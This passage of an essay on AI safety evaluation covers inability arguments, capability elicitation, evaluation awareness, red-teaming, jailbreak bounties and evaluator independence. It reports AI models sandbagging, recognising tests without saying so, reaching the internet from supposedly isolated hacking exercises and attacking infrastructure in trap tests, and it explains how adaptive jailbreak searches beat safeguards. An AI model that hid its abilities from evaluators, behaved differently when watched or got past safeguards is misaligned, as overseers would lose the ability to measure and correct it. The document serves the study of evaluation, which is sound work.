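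Other recommendations apply to particular inferences in Kane's framework. For scoring, Anthropic advises developers to check AI graders against human experts, and suggests in separate guidance that they split a complicated judgement into several dimensions, each graded pass or fail. Reporting statistical uncertainty helps with generalisation. For extrapolation, developers should test longer conversations, because people extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. The separate guidance adds that evaluators should access the model in a way that matches the claim.

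Anthropic also wants developers to document their testing set-ups so that others can reproduce the results. Outsiders need this documentation because much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models (Business Standard, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. Some evaluations run with the usual safeguards switched off, and a model may then probe beyond the test environment. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This precaution is sensible, but it makes a hacking test less like a real attack, so the developer has to justify a larger extrapolation from the test result to real use.

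### Kinds of evidence

Batalis (2026) writes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that biologists learn to ask two questions about any experiment: what did the researchers actually measure, and which claims does that support? Batalis, who works at CSET, thinks people should read AI evaluations the same way. A developer can also ask these questions before running a test, to choose the kind of evidence its sub-claim needs.

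Benchmarks, agent tasks (in which the model works through a job by itself with tools) and human trials form a rough scale from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic. Expert judgement and deployment data don't fit on this scale. Expert judgement is often the only evidence available for whether a test resembles the real activity, but it can be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both the success rates and the effect of AI. Deployment data come from real users in real settings, which removes most of the extrapolation, but they are available only after the developer has released the model.

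| Kind of evidence | A sub-claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model answers at least 90% of virology questions of this type correctly. | People may not be able to turn correct answers into successful work. |
| Agent task | With these tools and this budget, the model breaks into the replica network in fewer than one attempt in twenty. | Tasks that a computer can score tend to be tidier than real ones. |
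| Human trial | Access to the model raises novices' success rate by no more than ten percentage points. | Few participants may succeed, and newer models may be out before the results are. |
| Expert judgement | The test includes the steps that stop most real attackers. | Experts can share the same mistake, and often no result exists to correct them. |
| Deployment data | Since release, monitoring has found fewer than 20 attempts at misuse per million conversations. | The data come after release and leave out whatever the monitoring missed. |

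## What it shows when a model fails a test

Suppose a model solves 3 of 40 hacking exercises, and its developer had decided beforehand that 20 would be too many. The developer would like to conclude that the model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. Its inability argument has five premises:

1. The model scored below the threshold.
2. The test was adequate, so a model that could do the harm would have scored higher.
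3. The evaluators drew out what the model can do.
4. The model did not hold back.
5. Outsiders will not soon draw out more.

The conclusion needs all five, and the score is direct evidence only for the one about the threshold.

A conclusion drawn from a model's failures can depend on very few tasks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports that the security company Pattern Labs gave the model 36 hacking challenges. It solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded from the failures on the hard challenges that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. But a model that could solve 40% of all challenges that hard would still fail all four in a random sample about one time in eight.

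The usual argument that a test is adequate is that passing it is easier than causing the harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this reasoning in January 2025, with the example that a model that does badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. The argument works only while models keep failing the quiz. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview was correcting laboratory instructions with 75% accuracy, close to the human experts' score of about 79%. Once a model passes, the developer no longer has this evidence that the model is safe, although the pass doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

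Even a model that could do the work will fail a broken task. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Evaluators can try to raise a model's score by writing better prompts, giving the model better tools, letting it work longer or try again, or training it further on the kind of task in the test.

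OpenAI tested GPT-5 on simulated computer networks, and several of the results depended on how much help the model was given. The main GPT-5 reasoning model broke into none of the networks when it had only a goal, but it occasionally broke into two of the easier ones when it also had a rough plan. Whether OpenAI should count those successes depends on the attacker in its risk model, because a professional could have written the plan but a novice could not.

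ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed the simplest of these scenarios in all 16 of its original attempts. When OpenAI later gave it 30 attempts, it succeeded once. A model that succeeds one time in thirty has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the original result was weak evidence of inability. OpenAI also found that the smaller GPT-5 model did better than the larger one. It thinks this is probably because the two models build their solutions differently. The larger one typically did less work before it stopped. If so, the larger model's score partly reflects how early it stopped, and a prompt to keep working might have raised the score.

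In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, measured how much scores rise when models can work for longer. They set budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and compared six models' average scores at the budgets evaluators normally use with their average scores at much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
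|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed a lot between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because evaluators already use generous budgets there. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference, so the size of a budget increase doesn't predict the gain.

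The table leaves out the most important result for a cyber inability argument. McFadyen and colleagues had data on ten models attempting 71 capture-the-flag exercises, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows where their scores would have levelled off. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets, so a developer that keeps the same budget from one release to the next may underestimate each model by more than the last.

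Scores rose by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark, when a model could submit more answers after its first. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when they didn't. An attacker trying to break into a server usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, so a hacking test without that feedback may be too hard. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, which suits claims about attackers who can keep trying.

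An evaluator can show that more effort no longer improves a model's results. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found that going beyond 5 million made little difference. It also found that the model did worse with OpenAI's own software for running it than with METR's. These checks make it less likely that METR missed a large capability, but they cover only the methods that METR thought of or that OpenAI told it about.

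### Three models that solve three exercises

A low score can have quite different causes. Imagine that three models each solve 3 of the 40 exercises. Model A lacks the skill. Model B has it, but its evaluators set too small a budget and it runs out of tokens halfway through most tasks. Model C has the skill and fails on purpose, which is sandbagging. The evaluators then give all three a larger budget, and afterwards train each on a few correct solutions to similar exercises. With invented numbers, the results might be:

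| | First test | Larger budget | Larger budget and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cannot do the tasks | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B: badly tested | 3 | 19 | 21 |
| C: underperforms on purpose | 3 | 3 | 24 |

The larger budget reveals B but not C, because C can waste ten million tokens as easily as one million. Training on correct solutions reveals C because the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers. A few solutions contain far too little information to teach hacking from scratch, so if the score jumps from 3 to 24 after this training, the model probably had most of the skill already.

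The developer can decide whether the inability argument works without knowing which kind of model it has. If the score stays at 5 after training, the argument passes this check. If the score rises above 20, the argument fails, whether the first test was poor or the model was hiding its ability. The kind of model does matter if the developer wants to argue that its model can be trusted, because model C has been deceiving its evaluators.

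This use of further training goes back to experiments in which researchers deliberately hid abilities in models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could measure the hidden ability by using the password, and they then tried to recover it without the password, as an outside evaluator would have to.

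On tasks that needed long answers, such as writing code, training a model on a single good demonstration often recovered most of its hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required training on a few hundred examples. Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, still often recovered the performance.

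In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but demonstrations from a different test didn't work reliably. Training also sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Real results for A and C could therefore look much more alike than they do in the table.

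Reinforcement learning is less dependable than the 2024 results suggested. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that it can fail to draw out an ability that a model withholds during that training, although training on example answers quickly recovered the ability.

This is a serious limitation for the most dangerous capabilities. A developer can easily find worked solutions to old hacking exercises, but can't write a correct demonstration of an attack that no human expert knows how to carry out. Greenblatt and colleagues had already warned that training may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task. All these experiments also used models that researchers had deliberately trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to may be harder to restore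 to full performance.

### When the model knows it is being tested

A model has to tell tests apart from other situations to look harmless in tests and stay useful elsewhere. In 2025, evaluators could sometimes see models doing this in their written reasoning. METR saw GPT-5 correctly name the exact METR task it was working on, though it guessed wrongly in other runs. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

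Evidence from 2026 suggests that evaluators can rely less on models to mention when they recognise a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card Anthropic published with that model in February. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did, but Anthropic believed it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. AISI, which tested an early version for three working days, also found that Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less, but was better at recognising a test when asked.

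Anthropic checked for sandbagging by having another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Researchers read the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging that the tested model never put into words "could easily go undetected" by this check.

This evidence weakens one of the five premises, that the model did not hold back. Evaluators had been treating the absence of suspicious reasoning as a sign of honest effort, but that absence is weaker evidence once a model can recognise a test without saying so. The evidence does not show that Opus 4.6 or any other model held back on a hacking test. A model that recognises a test may instead try harder, as students usually do in an exam.

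Anthropic also tried suppressing the model's internal signals that it was being tested. The model then became somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, while most other results changed little. This matters more to a developer arguing that its model behaves well than to one arguing that its model lacks a skill, since a model can behave well in a test just because it recognises the test.

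thezvi suggests another defence against sandbagging, which is to look for scores that don't fit together. A model that writes excellent software but can't find an obvious security flaw deserves a closer look. The comparison needs care, because a developer that had removed hacking material from the training data would hope to see exactly this pattern.

### Leaving a safety margin

Outsiders can keep working on a model long after its developer has stopped testing it, and they may have help that didn't exist during the tests. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which strong models wrote supporting software for weaker ones, typically using only five trial evaluations. The gains were large and reliable, though they shrank as the weaker model got better. The tasks were puzzles about what other people believe, not cyberattacks, but the results are still a reason to expect that releasing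 a new model could make an old one more capable.

No test can show what future tools will do, so developers allow for them with a safety margin. The threshold is 20 exercises out of 40, or 50%. Suppose the developer allows 12 percentage points for larger budgets, roughly the gain on FrontierMath, and 15 points for better tools over the next year. A model that solves 8 exercises scores 20%, but the 95% interval for that score runs up to about 35%, and adding 27 points gives 62%, well over the threshold. A model that solves 3 has an interval that ends at about 20%, so the same allowances bring it to 47%, just under the threshold.

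METR built such a margin into its argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered the dangers that AI might speed up AI research more than tenfold and that it might survive and gather resources outside human control. METR simulated many plausible combinations of the model's current time horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models were improving, and projected each one six months ahead. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had the model for 60 days before release. Only 2.5% of the projected time horizons for April 2026 were above 13 hours 25 minutes. METR set its upper bound at 20 hours to be safe, and judged that even a model with that horizon would not be capable enough to pose either danger.

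The measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, so the bound was more than seven times as high, which is less than three doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, as METR's more recent data suggested, a model would reach the bound in a little under a year. If the true horizon was at the top of METR's interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, that would take about seven months.

METR explicitly excluded sudden breakthroughs from the forecast and asked OpenAI whether its assumptions were reasonable. The margin also depends on being able to measure later models. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out three months later, METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether the model's horizon was below 20 hours.

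### METR's argument about GPT-5

METR had made a similar argument for GPT-5 in August 2025, after three weeks of testing. According to OpenAI's system card, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, significantly mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or survive and replicate outside human control. It expected these conclusions to hold for later models if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on OpenAI's o3.

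METR's evidence fits the five premises fairly well, though METR did not set it out in this way.

| Premise | What METR observed | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | A time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, which seemed far from enough for these dangers | – |
| Adequate test | At least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, where METR was confident the failures were real | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results. |
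| Capability drawn out | Checks on whether the time horizon was robust | OpenAI knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. |
| No holding back | A review of 789 runs that found no clear evidence of sandbagging | OpenAI had not suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. |
| No large gain soon | Results in line with the long-term trend | The capabilities were consistent with the growth in training compute. |

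METR could not have learnt most of what is in the last column by testing the model, because only OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-5 and which tools its staff used. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the results weren't misleading. That is reasonable, since specific written answers are harder to fudge than a general promise of openness, but the answers came from the company that wanted to release the model. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, METR said that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements of this kind and was assuming they were true. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to stop it publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

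The premise about holding back has another weakness. METR had taken no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so it thought a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests that way. It was reassured because faking the results without detection seemed well beyond current models. The conclusion that GPT-5 lacked the dangerous skills therefore depends partly on the claim that it also lacked the skill to hide them. METR based that claim on its experience with earlier models and OpenAI's account of the training, as well as GPT-5's own scores. But the reassurance weakens as models improve, and METR expected to need much more rigorous methods, including stronger training-based elicitation, as models approached dangerous levels.

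The evaluation also came too late to prevent some of the harms it addressed. A model can sabotage research inside the company, or thieves can steal it, before any public release. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed.

### What "cannot rule out" asserts

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. Taken literally, this means only that OpenAI's evidence was too weak to rule out the capability. OpenAI could have said this whether it thought the chance that Astra had the capability was 10% or 90%, and a developer that had run no tests could truthfully say the same of any model.

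Outsiders can learn about Astra from OpenAI's statement only if they also know the reason for it. OpenAI made the statement because Astra had performed strongly in preliminary tests. It could therefore no longer say with confidence that the model was below the threshold, which is the first premise of an inability argument. If OpenAI had made the same statement because it doubted its own tests, outsiders would have learned much less about Astra.

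In under four weeks, OpenAI went from being unable to deny a capability to asserting it. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold.

The new evidence was the kind that supports a positive claim. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra did far better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra also used flaws it had discovered to build working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

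OpenAI still had to make an inference, because one way to meet the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples cover only a few. But OpenAI needed less certainty to call Astra dangerous than it would have needed to call it harmless, since wrongly treating a model as dangerous delays a product, while wrongly treating it as harmless could give criminals a powerful hacking tool. OpenAI had acted on this difference on 7 August, when it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

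By 1 September, OpenAI's case for release depended on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A model that recognised the trap would also have left it alone, so evaluation awareness is a more direct problem here than in a hacking test.

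### A prediction from January 2025

The evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris told Transformer in January 2025 that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to rely on safeguards instead, but thought the industry was "not at all" ready for that, because tests of safeguards were still rudimentary.

The prediction was about right in biology and slightly early in cyber security. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High capability in biology and citing safeguards to justify its release, as it had already done for ChatGPT agent. The company was no longer relying on the models being unable to help a novice make a weapon, though this did not prove that either model could. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cyber security, and it reached Critical with Astra that September.

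The prediction was wrong about automated AI research and survival outside human control during the period it covered. In November 2025, METR was still arguing that models were unable to do either. In June 2026, it still doubted that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, but it had no robust time horizon to support that view.

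## Controlled testing and adversarial evidence gathering

If a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to show that the model's safeguards work. Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help people break into hospital networks. It could write 1,000 requests for such help, send them to the model and count the refusals. It could also offer $50,000 to anyone who gets the model to help. If the model refuses every request and nobody wins the prize, the results support two different versions of the claim: that the model refuses requests like the ones tested, and that it is hard to get help from the model even for people who are trying to get around its safeguards.

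Sending the 1,000 requests is evaluator-controlled testing, in which the evaluator sets the tasks, conditions, scoring and stopping point in advance. The prize pays for adversarial evidence gathering, in which someone searches for a case where the claim fails and adapts the search to what they have found so far.

| | Controlled test | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs? | The evaluator, before the test starts | The searcher, during the search |
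| Does the method adapt? | No | Yes, each attempt can build on the last |
| When does it stop? | After a number of attempts fixed in advance | When the searcher succeeds or runs out of time, money or ideas |
| What does the result estimate? | A failure rate under stated conditions | No rate. It produces a counterexample, or a record of how much effort failed to find one |
| Can others repeat it? | Yes, and they should get a similar rate | They can rerun a successful attack, but another searcher would search differently |

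A controlled test can use inputs that are as deceptive as the evaluator wants. If the evaluator writes 1,000 trick requests and sends them all unchanged, the result is still the rate at which tricks of that kind work on the model. The test becomes a search once someone reads the model's first answer before choosing the second request.

Suppose a searcher gets the model to help on her fortieth attempt and stops. She chose each attempt using what she had learnt from the earlier ones, and she stopped because she had succeeded, so her result doesn't show that the model fails one time in forty. Someone less skilled might have needed 4,000 attempts, while the searcher may now be able to repeat her success every time.

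The rate from a controlled test is only as reliable as the evaluator's control over the conditions. OpenAI reported that Irregular, one of its outside testers, meant to isolate its hacking exercises from the internet, but a set-up mistake let the models get online. Scores from those exercises aren't valid estimates of how isolated models would perform.

"Adversarial" can also mean that the model resists the test, for example by sandbagging, or that the party supplying the evidence gains from one answer, as a developer does when passing the test lets it start selling its model. A company's own red team may try as hard as anyone to break a model, even though the company would profit if the team failed. An academic who measures refusal rates with a fixed list of requests may have no stake in the result.

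### One failure in 100,000

Imagine a lock with five dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. Only one of the 100,000 combinations opens it. The chance that at least one of n random tries opens it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

which is about 1% for 1,000 tries. It takes about 69,000 tries to have an even chance, and about 300,000 to have a 95% chance.

Now suppose each dial clicks faintly when it reaches the right digit. Someone who listens can set the dials one at a time, in at most ten tries each, or 50 in all.

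If a model's safeguards fail on one request in 100,000, then 1,000 random requests will almost certainly all get refusals. A tester who can tell from the model's answers that she is getting closer may find the failure in an afternoon. If the answers don't show this, she has to rely on luck or on knowing where such failures tend to occur.

Both results can be true. The tester can say that requests like the ones on the list rarely succeed, since one in 100,000 is rare, and the searcher can still produce a request that succeeds. They would contradict each other only if the tester had claimed that no request ever works, or the searcher had claimed that the model often fails.

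The developer can use the failure rate to estimate how many failures to expect from people who aren't looking for them. If such people send ten million requests like those in the test each year, about 100 will get through. But an attacker who finds a request that works can reuse it or post it online, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%. Safeguards generally do worse against attackers who adapt than on fixed test sets. A developer worried about attackers therefore needs to know how hard failures are to find, and a low failure rate on random requests is only weak evidence that they are hard to find.

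In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it used 1,000 attacks on each model that software had randomly assembled from publicly documented methods, and 500 that experts had guided. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cyber security.

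| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks worked, compared with 46% of the guided ones. Random attacks also exaggerated the difference between the two weaker models, succeeding 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, compared with 1.7 times for guided attacks.

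FAR.AI reported how much it had spent without success on the two models that withstood its attacks. This is better than calling them "secure", because a bigger budget or an unpublished method might still succeed. It is also compatible with OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests designed to get round its restrictions, because a model can comply with many individual requests even if no single attack works across most of a field.

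### When success rates can be compared

People often summarize a red-team exercise by its attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked, and use these rates to rank models or attack methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rates don't support many of these rankings. The paper treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, just as the survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate of the rate for all patients with the disease, and sets two conditions for a fair comparison.

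They call the first condition conceptual coherence, meaning that it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities. No doctor would accept that a new drug is better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study gave the rival a single response to each harmful request, but gave its own method 392 responses and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful. If a request works only 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 independent tries is

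1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

so the extra attempts alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the study. In another case, Chouldechova and colleagues gave plain, unmodified requests 50 attempts each, about as many as an earlier study had given its attack methods. The plain requests succeeded 83% of the time on an older model, compared with the 88% that the earlier study had reported for its best method. The two studies judged success in slightly different ways, so the five-point gap means little.

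A model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on what is counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large public contest held that year, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. But models failed on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours after one attempt at each, and most failed on nearly all of them after ten attempts. Every model eventually failed on every behaviour. The same results could therefore be quoted selectively to make the models look safe (3.4%) or dangerous (100%).

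The other condition is measurement validity, which is much the same as construct validity. A test can fail it by using requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests meant to break AI companies' rules and found that it included a question about how to use adult dating apps. They thought only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so a model that sensibly answered the other nine would look unsafe.

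Mistakes by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give a harmful response half the time, and a judge who is right about 80% of each system's responses. Out of 100 responses from each, the judge's decisions would be:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
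| Harmful responses that the judge marks as harmful | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses that the judge marks as harmful | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Apparent success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse only because the judge more readily labels its responses harmful. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate wouldn't reveal this, so Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack. They also ask researchers to define what they are measuring, compare only comparable results, and check that complying with each request would be harmful.

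FAR.AI's comparison does well on the first condition, because every model faced the same number of attacks under the same rule. An uneven judge could still have distorted the gap between Grok and Gemini, but it could hardly explain a difference of 448 universal jailbreaks versus none.

None of this criticism applies to red teaming meant only to show that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that one good example is enough for that purpose and that a rate is unnecessary.

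### Red-team exercises and bounties

In early bounty programmes, developers paid outsiders to attack a safeguard and reported how much effort the outsiders had made. Anthropic invited independent testers to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The testers had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's figures for the exercise: 183 active participants, more than 3,000 hours over two months, and a reward of up to $15,000.

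Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Four teams passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000.

The report that 183 people had failed was still true after the challenge, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that no universal jailbreak of such a system existed. The first group attacked a prototype, which may have differed from the system in the public challenge, and the challenge attracted more people. Either difference could explain why only the second search succeeded, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which one did.

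The rules of a bounty also limit what it can reveal. In *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all five of its biosafety questions with a single prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI turned this into a permanent private programme, raised the reward to $50,000 and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A participant who gets only one dangerous answer receives at most a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, although one answer may be all that some criminals need.

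OpenAI's public bounty for other safety problems has different limits. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and someone who hijacks an AI agent has to be able to reproduce the result at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The reproduction rule spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten. An attacker who made seven independent attempts with such an attack would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Readers would need to know these rules to interpret a statement from OpenAI that it had received no valid reports.

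The number of searchers can also be misleading. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members. In its first contest, in 2024, the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne, and clever participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The models are now much harder to break, and attacking AI agents takes more technical skill. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Fewer successful attacks in a contest could therefore mean that the safeguards have improved, that the best searchers have gone elsewhere, or both.

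Other exercises deliberately recruit widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot for the US standards agency NIST that was open to all US residents and enrolled 457 of them to attack three models. It also covers a challenge that Singapore organised to look for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, a task for which even expert hackers would be poorly suited if they spoke only English.

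### Who searches and on what terms

Anyone with access to the same model can try a reported attack, so it matters little whether the person who found it wanted the reward or disliked the company. When a searcher reports finding nothing, readers have to trust that the searcher was skilled, tried hard and reported everything. In a controlled test, they also have to trust whoever chose the tasks. Conflicts of interest therefore affect the evidence that supports a safety claim more than the evidence that refutes it.

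The developer's own staff have the best access. They can look at the training data, switch off one safeguard at a time and see how close a filter came to blocking a request, so they can tell when an attack is getting closer to working, which outsiders can't. But they also work for the company that wants to release the model. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticises a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

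Developers therefore also bring in outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects them to confirm developers' claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks. OpenAI describes some of this work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. But the developer still decides how much time they get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra, had agreed to five business days but received four, so it tested less than it had planned. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

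Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses bad terms may get no access, and at the time no law required developers to use outside evaluators. Kokotajlo wants a law that requires such evaluations and sets how extensive they should be.

Evaluators can depend on developers without taking a fee. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with their employees. Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the building blocks for assurance cases, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone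 with such ties might leave few people who could do the work.

Gray Swan has stronger commercial ties. According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and 11 system cards mention its work. Co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These ties would be a reason to want a second opinion if Gray Swan reported that a client's model was hard to break, but they don't cast doubt on attacks that its contestants find.

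Government institutes don't need developers as customers, and they can bring knowledge of national security that private evaluators lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, which a fixed test might not have included, it found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time.

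But the agreements behind this work are voluntary, and governments may also want people to use AI. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls outside evaluators crucial to "trusted adoption" of advanced AI. It gives shared guidance from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the European Union.

Independent researchers who use the public product can usually publish whatever they find. They have the least access, but this matters less if the claim is about attackers who also have only the public product. Bounty programmes can offer testers money and access in exchange for some of their freedom to publish. Anthropic gives the testers it accepts free use of a model, and OpenAI's biology programme requires secrecy from its testers.

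### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Like METR, it pointed out that outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, too late to prevent harm inside the company. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by sending requests to a model.

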